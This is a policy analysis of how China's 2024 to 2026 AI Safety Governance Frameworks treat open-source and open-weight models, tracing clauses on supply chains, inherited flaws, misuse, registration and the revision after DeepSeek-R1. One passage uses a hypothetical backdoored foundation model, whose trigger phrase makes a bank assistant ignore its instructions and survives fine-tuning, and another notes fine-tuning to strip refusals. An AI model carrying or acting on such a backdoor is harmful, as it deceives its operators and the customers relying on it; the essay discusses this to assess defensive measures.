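# What China's 2024 and 2025 AI Safety Governance Frameworks say about open-source models

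## The two frameworks and what they mean by open source

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and recommends measures against them. TC260, the committee that drafts most of China's technical standards on AI safety, published version 1.0 in September 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. Version 1.0 mentions open source once, as a remedy in case foreign governments disrupt the AI supply chain. Version 2.0 also lists open-source models among the risks, because criminals can retrain a model that anyone may download, and flaws in it can pass to whatever others build on it.

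*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the Chinese government as still generally supportive of open models, but calls version 2.0 the first authoritative discussion of their risks.

### Who issued them

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) released version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 in Guangzhou, at the main forum of China's National Cybersecurity Week. Version 2.0 came out at the same forum on 15 September 2025.

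The committee formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the state agency for technical standards, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's regulator of the internet, data and AI, steers its work on AI. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) names the SAC as the committee's founder, and the committee's name on the cover of version 1.0 ends in "of SAC". Sheehan and Singer place the committee under the CAC. Gao Lin, who directs a CAC bureau, counted version 1.0 among the "landmark achievements" of government efforts, as MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reported, and the CAC announced that version 2.0 was written under its guidance.

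TC260 led work on the first version, with input from across the Chinese AI field. For the second, CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting with AI institutes, research bodies and companies. The CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes these roles. The second version is still formally a "technical document" of TC260. The acknowledgments include leading laboratories and universities along with Alibaba and Huawei, so companies that would have to follow any later rule contributed to the text.

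### What force they have

Neither version is law. Version 1.0 words nearly every duty as a "should" and contains no penalties. *Governance framework promotes AI security* (Qiu, 2024) reports that TC260 presented that version as technical guidance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists version 2.0 among non-binding guidance for policymakers and organisations. The entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, labels version 1.0 "enacted" and gives the date 1 September 2024. The label wrongly suggests a statute, and the date is eight days too early.

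The framework matters because TC260 and the regulators build on it. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, the committee released a draft "AI Safety Standards System", which outlines the technical standards that would put the framework into practice. Sheehan and Singer report that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were final and in effect by October. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which also has no legal force, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

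Unlike the two frameworks, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a finished standard. China's market regulator (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration (SAC) issued it for chatbots and similar services on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Even so, its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought it unclear how far anyone could enforce the stricter parts, given how hard Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

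Regulators can also use the framework directly. In an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators can measure a company's conduct against it. Wen added that companies have a commercial reason to comply, because following the guidance voluntarily gains them credit with their customers. Both points seem to apply equally to the earlier versions.

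Some of the text may be meant for foreign readers. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and published both versions in Chinese and English. Sheehan and Singer consider this evidence but conclude that the main audience is Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They note that the CAC unveiled version 2.0 at a domestic event a week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China presented a separate AI initiative. The follow-up standards are probably the best evidence for their view, since a text written only to impress foreign readers would not need them.

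### How the documents work

Both versions list risks and attach remedies to each. A technical countermeasure is a safeguard that developers, service providers or users apply. A governance measure is a wider policy step, such as a standard, a register or a system for sharing information. Safety guidelines set out good practice for the people who make and use AI.

Version 1.0 names 26 risks, and one of them, the illegal collection and use of data, shows how the document's parts connect. Developers may gather training data without consent or misuse personal information. In a table at the end of the document, TC260 matches this risk with countermeasure 4.1.2(a), under which everyone involved should follow data security rules at each step from collection to deletion, and with a governance measure, better regulation of data security and personal information. In the guidelines, TC260 asks developers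 to make sure their data sources are clear and advises ordinary users not to enter sensitive information unnecessarily.

The matching is rougher than it looks in the table. TC260 assigned governance measures to whole groups of risks, so all 13 risks in the half of the table on AI applications share the same five measures. Some of the technical matches are also odd. The countermeasures for improper or poisoned training data include 4.1.2(f), a clause about cross-border data flows and export controls, which would not stop an attacker from tampering with a dataset. An entry in the table is evidence that the drafters connected a risk with a measure, but not that the measure works. That difference becomes important when the risk comes from a model that thousands of strangers have already downloaded.

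Version 2.0 keeps this structure, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from the office of Europe's seconded standardisation expert in China. The drafters changed three things within it:

- They added a category of risk. Version 1.0 has inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and application risks, which come from its use. Version 2.0 also has "derivative" risks, meaning effects on society at large such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies.
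- They introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is in use.
- They rearranged the safety guidelines. In 2024 these went by audience, with separate lists for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. In 2025 they followed the life of a system from development through deployment to everyday use.

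Despite the shared word, derivative risks have no particular connection with derivative models, a term explained below. Geopolitechs wrongly says that version 1.0 also includes derivative risks. That 2024 text has only the other two categories, although it covers some of the social effects under the heading of ethics.

### Foundation models, weights and the word "open"

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build applications or further models. In the Chinese legal study *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, Zhou (2024) attributes its versatility to self-supervised training on enormous amounts of data. In this method, the correct answers come from the data itself (the next word of a sentence, for instance), so nobody has to label it. Zhou also observes that some of a foundation model's risks reach society through the applications that depend on it.

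Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone who has the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model or change it. People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on medical questions, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Each result is a derivative model, which its maker can publish for others to alter again. Defect propagation occurs when a flaw in the foundation model survives these changes and appears in models and services built on it.

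A developer who keeps a model's weights private and sells access through its own servers can withdraw or disable the model after release, but nobody can do that to copies on other people's machines. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a European policy report on open-weight AI, also says that models whose weights have been released can no longer be contained, and that others can fine-tune them to get around the safeguards.

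"Open source" is a looser term than these. In software it means that the author publishes the human-readable code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The idea fits AI poorly, because no person wrote the weights and reading them explains little. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition for software, issued one for AI in October 2024, a month after version 1.0 of the framework. It requires the training code and detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. Many models advertised as open source would not meet this definition, because their makers publish the weights and not much else. The exact term for such a model is "open-weight". NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, counts a foundation model as open if the public can download its weights. Chinese writers have not settled on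 a meaning either, and *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report, describes considerable disagreement over the term.

TC260 did not define "open source" in 2024. Version 1.0 has no glossary and uses the term once, in a sentence about making "AI technologies" available "under open-source terms", next to a call to develop chips, frameworks and software jointly. This is the older, licensing sense of the term, which covers much more than models. By 2025, TC260 was applying it to models in particular. Sheehan and Singer quote a sentence from version 2.0 on "foundation models and open-source models". The sentence does not define the term, but they take it to refer to models with open weights.

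The Chinese vocabulary of the third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), supports their reading. The committee contrasts 开源模型 (*kaiyuan moxing*, "open-source models") with 闭源模型 (*biyuan moxing*, "closed-source models"). One weakness it identifies in open-source models is that nobody can update or repair every copy. This is because people can download the weights, and it would be true even if the licence were restrictive or the training data secret. The same edition uses 基础大模型 (*jichu da moxing*) for large foundation models and 模型权重 (*moxing quanzhong*) for model weights. So the sensible reading of "open-source model", at least from 2025 on, is a model whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds.

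### How far to trust the English

The English versions are official, so they are good evidence of what the drafters meant, but they are less reliable on exact wording. Chinese has one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security, so translators have to choose. TC260's English title uses "safety", while Xinhua's report of the same document uses "security". The contents page of version 3.0 translates 衍生 (*yansheng*), the word used for derivative risks, as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. In CSET's translation of a draft standard from the same committee, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), "fine-tuning" translates a phrase that literally means "optimisation training".

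Version 2.0 also circulates in more than one English wording. In a passage on jobs, Sheehan and Singer quote that the value of labour "as a production factor is diminished", while Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a report for the state newspaper *China Daily*, uses "weakened". The difference doesn't matter there, but an argument about open-source models that depends on a single English verb or adjective would need to be checked against the Chinese text.

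For version 1.0, the comparison uses the English text that TC260 supplied to SESEC, including the table of risks and measures. SESEC published this text but disclaimed responsibility for any errors. For version 2.0, the comparison uses the English passages that Sheehan and Singer and Jiang quote, which are solid evidence of what the document includes but weaker evidence of what it omits. For version 3.0, it uses the bilingual edition on the CAC's website.

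## September 2024: open source as a remedy for supply-chain risk

Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) mentions open source once, in clause 5.5, which lists ways to strengthen the AI supply chain. Several other clauses apply to open models without mentioning them. They cover flaws that spread when people reuse a model, crime and weapons, exports and registration, and who is responsible for a system built on someone else's model. Section 3 of the framework covers risks, section 4 technical countermeasures, section 5 governance measures, and section 6 guidelines for particular groups.

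### Why releasing technology would protect supplies

In clause 3.1.3(c), TC260 notes that the AI industry depends on a highly globalised supply chain and warns that "certain countries" may disrupt it with technology barriers and export restrictions, leaving developers without chips, software or tools. To address this risk, TC260 proposes in clause 5.5 to share knowledge, release AI technologies under open-source terms, develop components jointly and use a wider range of suppliers.

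TC260 did not name the countries. The state newspaper report *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (Global Times, 2023) was more direct and contrasted China's open approach with a "US blockade". Version 1.0 builds on that initiative, a diplomatic proposal, and takes most of the language in both clauses from it. One paragraph of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) contains both the call to release AI technologies under open-source terms and the complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

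The framework's borrowing from the *Global AI Governance Initiative* looks like policy. SESEC reported that within weeks of the initiative's launch, Gao Lin of the CAC told a TC260 standards meeting to use it as a guiding framework for new standards. The framework probably draws on the initiative's Chinese text, which objects to "maliciously" (恶意) cutting off the supply chain. The initiative's English version omits the adverb, but the English version of 3.1.3(c) includes it. The initiative's Chinese text also has no word for "terms". It urges countries to open-source AI technologies (开源人工智能技术), so the translators seem to have added the licensing language.

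The framework presents open source as a way to prevent supply disruptions, whereas the initiative included it in an appeal for every country, large or small, to have an equal right to develop AI.

TC260 did not explain its reasoning, but the likely reasoning is straightforward. A foreign government can order a company to stop selling a product or to close a customer's account, but it cannot take back a program or model that a Chinese laboratory has already downloaded under a licence allowing anyone to use and change it. Using more open software therefore leaves a foreign government less to cut off. If developers in several countries maintain the software together, no single government controls it. TC260 later listed the fact that open-source models cannot be recalled after release as one of their weaknesses.

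The argument works better for software than for chips. A laboratory can keep running a program after its supplier has gone, but replacing a chip requires a factory, which publishing models does not provide. Even for software, open foreign technology protects a Chinese developer most directly. Releasing Chinese technology helps more slowly, if others adopt it, improve it and share their improvements. Clause 5.5 mentions building "an open ecosystem", which may refer to this process, but TC260 did not develop the point.

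In the table at the end of the document, TC260 also assigned measure 5.5 to two neighbouring risks, threats to computing infrastructure and the exploitation of defects and backdoors in developers' toolkits and libraries. (A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, or a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave.) Formally, this makes open-sourcing part of the remedy for backdoors. One could argue that it helps because more people can inspect public code, but TC260 did not make that argument. The pairing probably arose because TC260 tends to assign governance measures to whole groups of risks.

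### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

In clause 3.2.1(e), TC260 observes that developers commonly build AI applications by re-engineering or fine-tuning a foundation model, and that security flaws in the foundation model will then spread to downstream models. Sheehan and Singer count this propagation of defects among the open-weight risks in version 2.0, released a year later, but only the link to open models was new in that version.

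The 2024 clause applies to closed models as well as open ones. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's own servers, and a flaw in that model would pass to the fine-tuned versions.

What TC260 recommended against this risk is much weaker than the description of it. These are the technical countermeasures that its table assigns to supply disruption, model reuse and deliberate misuse:

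| Risk | Countermeasure | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted supplies, 3.1.3(c) | 4.1.3(d) | Consider supply-chain security; track and repair flaws in software and hardware |
| Cyberattacks, 3.2.1(d) | 4.2.1(a) | Protect the model from tampering during operation |
| Flaws passed on by reuse, 3.2.1(e) | 4.2.1(a) and (b) | Protect the model from tampering during operation; put a safeguard on outputs of sensitive data |
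| Crime, 3.2.2(b) | 4.2.2(a) and (b) | Limit services and remove features open to abuse; trace end use |
| Weapons, 3.2.2(c) | 4.2.2(a) and (b) | Limit services and remove features open to abuse; trace end use |

Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on a foundation model with a backdoor, so that a certain phrase makes the model ignore its instructions. Fine-tuning the model on banking questions may well leave the backdoor in place. Under 4.2.1(a), the bank should prevent anyone from interfering with the model while it is running, but nobody has to, because the flaw was there before the bank switched it on. Under 4.2.1(b), the bank should make sure the system follows the law when it outputs personal information and important data. That could limit the damage if the backdoor leaks customer records, but not if it makes the assistant give false advice.

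Neither countermeasure includes a test for inherited flaws. The stated aim of 4.2.1(a), "to ensure reliable outputs", could be read to cover such flaws, since a model that has one is not reliable. But China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translates the Chinese differently, in a way that makes this reading difficult. In its version, the mechanism should prevent untrustworthy results "due to interference and tampering during the operation of the model". Using a trigger phrase could still count as interference, and a filter might block the phrase if the bank already knew it, but the bank would have to test the model for inherited flaws to find it.

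Ma (2024), in *Facing AI, Employing A Safe Approach*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, reprinted the table with the same entries, so the pairing is not an error in one copy of the document. TC260 assigned 4.2.1(a) to four of the five cyberspace risks, including deepfakes that fool facial recognition, which suggests that it gave model reuse little individual thought.

The same text contains better remedies, but TC260 matched none of them with model reuse. Under 4.1.1(b), developers should follow secure development standards that remove as many flaws from models as possible, which would deal with the problem at its source. Clause 4.1.3(d) calls for tracking flaws in software and hardware and repairing them in time. Under 5.7, the authorities and companies should share information about vulnerabilities, which is how the bank might learn that its foundation model has a backdoor.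 TC260 put 5.7 beside the three risks from AI systems, in the other half of the table.

This probably has to do with TC260 treating supply-chain risk mainly as the risk of losing access to components. It put the danger of receiving a bad model under a separate heading, with separate remedies. Software engineers also use "supply chain" for the components in a product, any of which may carry a defect, and a foundation model is one such component. But the list in 4.1.3(d) covers chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources, and does not mention models.

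In 4.1.3(b), TC260 also recommends better detection of risks on platforms "where multiple AI models or systems congregate". That could describe a site such as Hugging Face, where developers publish and download models. But the stated aim is to keep attacks on the platform from affecting the models it supports, and the clause contains no duty to check for flawed models uploaded by their own makers.

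### Misuse without a distinction between open and closed

Three clauses cover deliberate misuse. According to 3.2.1(d), AI can make cyberattacks easier by helping attackers find vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code and send phishing emails. Under 3.2.2(b), AI might teach techniques, conceal criminal acts or create tools for crimes related to terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs. In 3.2.2(c), TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. That clause also covers cyber weapons that automatically discover and exploit vulnerabilities, so part of the cyber risk appears twice, under different countermeasures.

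None of the three distinguishes open models from closed ones. They cover both, because TC260 addressed its countermeasures to AI developers in general, including companies that publish their weights. But it wrote the remedies with a running service in mind. Clause 4.2.2(a) calls for limiting the service to what the user actually needs, and 4.2.2(b) calls for better tracing of where AI systems end up, to keep them out of weapons manufacture. Both require someone who operates the system or at least knows who does. The remedy for cyberattacks is odder still, because it is 4.2.1(a) again, and protecting a model from tampering does not stop a criminal from asking an intact model to write a phishing email.

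TC260 included one measure against weapons that takes effect before release. Under 4.1.2(c), developers should keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. If a model never learned this information, no copy of it will contain it, so this is arguably the most relevant clause in version 1.0 for anyone who intends to publish weights. In the table, however, TC260 listed the measure under poisoned training data and data leaks, but not under weapons.

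AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, raised a version of this problem in 2024. It welcomed the attention to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but found that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". This criticism is fair for cyberattacks but slightly harsh for weapons, because 4.1.2(c) and 4.2.2(b) both mention them explicitly, regardless of how the table treats 4.1.2(c).

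### Exports, registration and responsibility

A few clauses touch on releasing or reusing a model without being about openness.

Under 4.1.2(f), anyone who provides AI models or algorithms abroad should comply with export control requirements. Because people in other countries can download a published model, this might limit the open releases that 5.5 encourages. TC260 did not explain whether posting weights on a public site counts as "external provision", or how a developer should reconcile the two clauses. The framework includes this requirement even though 3.1.3(c) lists other countries' export restrictions as a threat to the supply chain. The clause appears among the measures for data risks, which suggests that it was not written with open releases in mind.

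Clause 5.1 proposes a register of AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold and of those used in particular industries. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold. Registered systems would need safety protection throughout their life cycle, from design to maintenance. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, interprets this as a possible future approval regime in which the authorities would assess and approve only these systems before they reach the market. That would be lighter than the practice of the time, which, as the firm describes it, required assessment and approval for all AI systems. The interpretation is plausible but goes beyond the English text, which uses the word "register" rather than "approve". Under either reading, the requirement would depend on capability or sector, so open and closed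 models of the same power would be treated alike. TC260 did not say whether a fine-tuned version of a registered model must be registered separately.

Guideline 6.2(e) is the closest version 1.0 comes to a rule for derivative models. Service providers should review the responsibility statements they receive from developers, so that responsibility can be traced back to "any recursively employed AI models", meaning models built on other models. For the bank in the earlier example, this would establish who made the foundation model and what they had accepted responsibility for. But the review only checks paperwork, and a model can be defective even if its statements are complete. The review also depends on a statement existing. A bank can demand one in the contract when it buys access to a closed model, but it may have only a licence to review if it downloads weights from a public site.

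Version 1.0 does not mention recalling weights. Its closest provisions apply to systems that someone still controls. Under 6.1(f), developers should be able to roll a commercial product back to an earlier version, and under 6.2(i), service providers should reserve the right to end a service when they detect misuse. Clause 5.7 proposes emergency plans and drills but does not describe how to handle a dangerous model already in circulation.

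TC260 considered weights leaving their developer's control only in 3.1.1(d), on theft and tampering, which includes parameters among the things attackers may steal or alter. The harms it lists are infringement of intellectual property, leaked business secrets, and unreliable or failed operation, all of which fall on the owner or on users of the altered system. It does not mention that a thief might use the stolen model for something dangerous, and the framework's treatment of openly released models has the same omission.

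### What readers noticed in 2024

Lawyers and analysts who wrote about version 1.0 in the autumn of 2024 paid little attention to what it said about open source. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, called the document a "roadmap" or even a "wishlist". The group mentioned the fear that other states would block the supply chain but not the open-source remedy. DLA Piper summarized clause 5.5 as strengthening the supply chain "by promoting knowledge sharing in AI", without mentioning open source. The firm listed security flaws from model reuse in its table of risks without comment.

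Ma's practical advice was to respect existing law on data, privacy and intellectual property, set up internal reviews and train staff. SESEC described the framework as a neutral "toolbox" that other countries could use, and expected new Chinese standards to follow its basic elements. One of the four draft standards that SESEC listed as open for comment dealt with the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data. This is somewhat relevant to derivative models, but it concerns the data a developer adds, not flaws in the base model. None of these four commentaries raised open models as a risk. Neither did Concordia AI's newsletter, although Concordia's interest in the most capable systems made its newsletter the most likely to do so.

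Other readers focused on matters of more immediate concern to companies. MLex led with tiered management and the traceability of AI services. *China TMT* (2024), a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird, presented the framework as a set of standards for data security and personal information, which is a narrow view because only four of the framework's 26 risks are classed as data risks. Mark's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024) compared China's framework with the American NIST framework.

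These texts are weak evidence of whether people in the field worried about open weights, because most are short notes for clients, and a lawyer summarising a document has little reason to discuss a risk that its drafters left out. They are better evidence that version 1.0 came across as a text about data, content, labelling and foreign pressure, with nothing to make a company hesitate before publishing a model. China Media Project predicted that the framework would have "multiple updates" and that its list of risks was liable to change fast.

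## September 2024 to September 2025: why the text was revised

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 says the framework was revised after a year mainly because AI had advanced faster than expected. According to Jiang, its preface singles out two breakthroughs: the arrival of much stronger reasoning models, and the open-sourcing of small, efficient models, which made AI systems far easier to deploy. So open models were part of the official reason for the revision, and the new text also covers them.

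Jiang's account of the preface names no company or model, but the description fits a run of Chinese releases that began with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Other events in the same twelve months may also have influenced the drafters, including a security warning about a popular tool for running open models, a plan for new technical standards and two policies promoting open source. The CAC mentioned none of these when it announced version 2.0. Any link between them and the revision is an inference, in some cases based only on timing.

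### DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of Qwen

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, that R1's capability and efficiency shocked investors. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

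The release fits both halves of the preface. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs powerful computers, but DeepSeek also published versions with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It made them by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Meinhardt and colleagues mention that a model with around 1 billion parameters can run on a smartphone, so an ordinary laptop could probably run the smallest of these versions.

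DeepSeek built the small versions on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, which makes them derivative models. If Alibaba's original contained a flaw, it could reach a customer through DeepSeek and then a third company, though neither had introduced it. TC260 had described this kind of inheritance in clause 3.2.1(e) of version 1.0, as a general observation about how developers work. DeepSeek published its models, a prominent example, within five months of that version.

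Licences were also becoming looser. DeepSeek had restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3 in December 2024, but it released R1 under the MIT License, which permits almost any use. Alibaba had limited some of its 2024 Qwen models to research, then released Qwen3 under a similarly permissive licence in April 2025. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June.

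Meinhardt and colleagues collected several measures of how widely Chinese models spread. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. From January 2025 onwards, people uploaded more new derivatives of Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models than of the main American and European ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that derivatives of Alibaba's models alone outnumbered those of Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's models combined. In September 2025, 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, and Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models.

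These measures are rough because people can run an open model on any suitable machine, and nobody has a complete record of where the models are in use. A downloaded model may never be used, and a derivative may be a hobbyist's experiment. The figures also cover users worldwide, so they are weak evidence of what was happening inside China. The last two figures came too late to influence a text published on 15 September, although the shift in uploads had been visible for months.

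Sheehan and Singer attribute version 2.0's closer attention to open source to the rapid spread of open models from Chinese developers. This goes a little further than the preface, which cites the models' efficiency and ease of deployment but, in Jiang's account, not their nationality. The inference is still reasonable, because open models were not new. Many Chinese laboratories had started by building on Llama, and Alibaba was publishing Qwen models well before version 1.0 appeared. By September 2025, however, the models were much more capable, many more people were building on them, and Chinese companies had become the main suppliers.

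*Open-Source AI*, a Chinese paper published in July 2025, welcomed lightweight open models because they were quickly reducing the cost of training and using AI. Two months later, nearly the same fact was cited as a reason to update the framework's list of risks for version 2.0.

### Local deployment and the Ollama warning

The clearest evidence that open models are used inside China comes from local government. By March 2025, at least 72 local agencies had built adapted versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. DeepSeek has no large cloud business, and it reportedly installed models on the premises of public-sector clients to meet their security requirements. State media described agencies fine-tuning these models with local data offices and technical partners, who sent feedback to DeepSeek's developers. Alibaba offers to build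 its open models into companies' own computing systems, partly in the hope of selling them other services on its cloud.

A government office that runs a model locally can keep its data on its own machines, but it also becomes responsible for maintenance. The operator of a closed model can correct a flaw once for all its customers, whereas each of the 72 agencies, or its contractor, would have to install the correction itself. Easier deployment may therefore have worried the drafting team. CNCERT/CC, which led the team, is an emergency response centre and would have to deal with the consequences of badly maintained systems.

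Ollama is a free program for downloading open models and running them on a user's own computer. On 3 March 2025 the National Cybersecurity Notification Centre, which is under the Ministry of Public Security, warned that Ollama's default settings could let outsiders reach a model without authorisation. The centre said that many organisations were deploying DeepSeek and similar models, and that most people who used Ollama for this had not changed the settings. It warned of leaked data, stolen computing power and interrupted services, and advised users to restrict network access and require authentication.

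The weakness was in the way people set up the software, so a sound model would have been just as exposed. Version 2.0 connects two different problems with open models: criminals retraining them and flaws passing to derivatives. The warning does support the drafters' more general point about deployment, since people with little knowledge of security could now run their own AI systems and many did it badly. But it came from a different agency six months before version 2.0, and the CAC did not cite it, so it is best treated as an example of the conditions in which the drafters worked.

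### Growing state support for open source

The government was promoting open models while the drafters were adding them to the list of risks. Meinhardt and colleagues trace official support for open-source AI to a 2017 national development plan, and two documents from the summer of 2025 extended that support.

The World AI Conference in Shanghai released the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July. It contains 13 proposals for international cooperation and promotes open-source AI as a way for countries to develop the technology together. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reported that the plan also calls for an "open source compliance system" and "technical safety guidelines for open source communities". The plan is the closest precedent for version 2.0 among that year's policies because it combined support for open source with a call for specific safety rules. Concordia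 AI doubted that the plan would have much practical effect, because the conference had issued it rather than the central government and nobody had publicly identified a body to carry it out.

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a plan to bring AI into almost every industry by 2035. CSET's translators highlighted its emphasis on a flourishing open-source ecosystem. The State Council encouraged academic institutions to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess performance.

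The Chinese government had good reasons to be pleased with the open releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that DeepSeek showed that China was less far behind than many people, probably including Chinese officials, had thought. Open release then brought Chinese technology into everyday use around the world, while American companies kept even their older models closed. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek succeeded with limited direct state support, if any. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted wide attention.

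The drafters probably did not want to discourage developers from publishing models, since the cabinet had encouraged open source only weeks earlier. They may have hoped to make open release easier to defend. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that official support could end quickly after a serious accident or a threat to national security. Addressing the risks early might make that less likely, but the drafters did not give this as a reason.

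A group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, took a similar position in the journal *Science* in the autumn of 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, they argued that China helps innovation by exempting the open-sourcing of models from its rules for companies that provide AI services, but that the possibility of extreme misuse calls for "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced models. Because of the exemption, a developer who only published weights was largely outside the binding rules, which may help to explain why a voluntary framework was the first authoritative text to discuss the risks of open models.

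Chinese researchers were already studying the problem too. Concordia AI's list of papers from June to September 2025 includes one from South China University of Technology on protecting open-weight models against malicious fine-tuning. It is unknown whether the drafters read it.

### The standards plan and official concern about safety

TC260 had begun turning version 1.0 into technical standards before anyone could have judged the effect of R1. Its draft AI Safety Standards System of January 2025 covers 24 existing and future standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Some standards already approved or in preparation deal with the use of AI in cyberattacks. TC260 planned others on topics including risk assessment, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and loss of human control. One proposed document would explain how to build safety guardrails,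 but Concordia AI could not tell whether drafting had begun.

Concordia AI's summary of the draft mentions no standard for open-source models. If the full draft has none either, TC260 was not yet treating open models as a separate subject in its planning at the start of 2025, and began to do so during the following eight months. This would fit the preface, since R1 and Qwen3 spread during those months.

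Senior politicians were also paying more attention to AI safety. On 25 February 2025 the government released a revised national emergency plan that lists AI among the risks to monitor. Three days later, President Xi Jinping presented AI safety as a matter of public security, alongside natural disasters, food safety and cybersecurity, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials. Concordia AI traces both the plan and Xi's remarks to a party resolution of July 2024, which came before both version 1.0 and R1. As Concordia AI describes them, neither is specifically about open models.

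Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes two trends that followed the release of R1: China pushed harder to spread AI through its economy and began to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely. Version 2.0 reflects both trends. But the party resolution shows that concern about safety was growing before DeepSeek became famous, so R1 cannot explain all of that concern.

### What the experts emphasised

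Jiang reports commentaries by two Chinese experts, who were more interested in human control than in open source. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which Wang called a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Version 2.0 adds a corresponding principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control.

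Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, similarly explained the principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival. Sheehan and Singer report that he considered the discussion of extreme risks, including weapons of mass destruction, one of the most important updates.

Jiang quotes neither of them on open models. This suggests that readers close to the drafting did not see the new text mainly as a response to open source, though it is weak evidence because a journalist chose the excerpts. Their emphasis on loss of control fits the other half of the preface, on reasoning models, since that concern grows as systems become more capable. A researcher at a government testing centre had already drawn attention to the loss-of-control provisions in version 1.0 when Chinese experts commented on it in the journal *China Information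 Security*.

### Weighing the explanations

A new version would probably have come out in September 2025 even if DeepSeek had never released R1. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has avoided new binding laws on AI and keeps its influence through annual updates of the framework. Both versions were released at the same yearly event, and the CAC described version 2.0 as part of a continuous effort to track risks and update the measures against them.

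Technical change best explains what the drafters added about open models. The drafters cited it themselves, outside analysts reached the same conclusion, and adoption figures show a large change at a time that fits this explanation. Geopolitechs also lists lightweight open models among the developments that prompted the revision, along with AI agents and advances in brain-computer interfaces. The published reasons may omit others that mattered, but nothing in the record supports a better explanation.

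The case that security incidents prompted the revision is much weaker. CNCERT/CC's leading role makes it plausible that practical experience influenced the text, and the Ollama warning shows that the authorities knew about insecure local deployments. But no incident appears in the preface as Jiang reports it or in the CAC's announcement.

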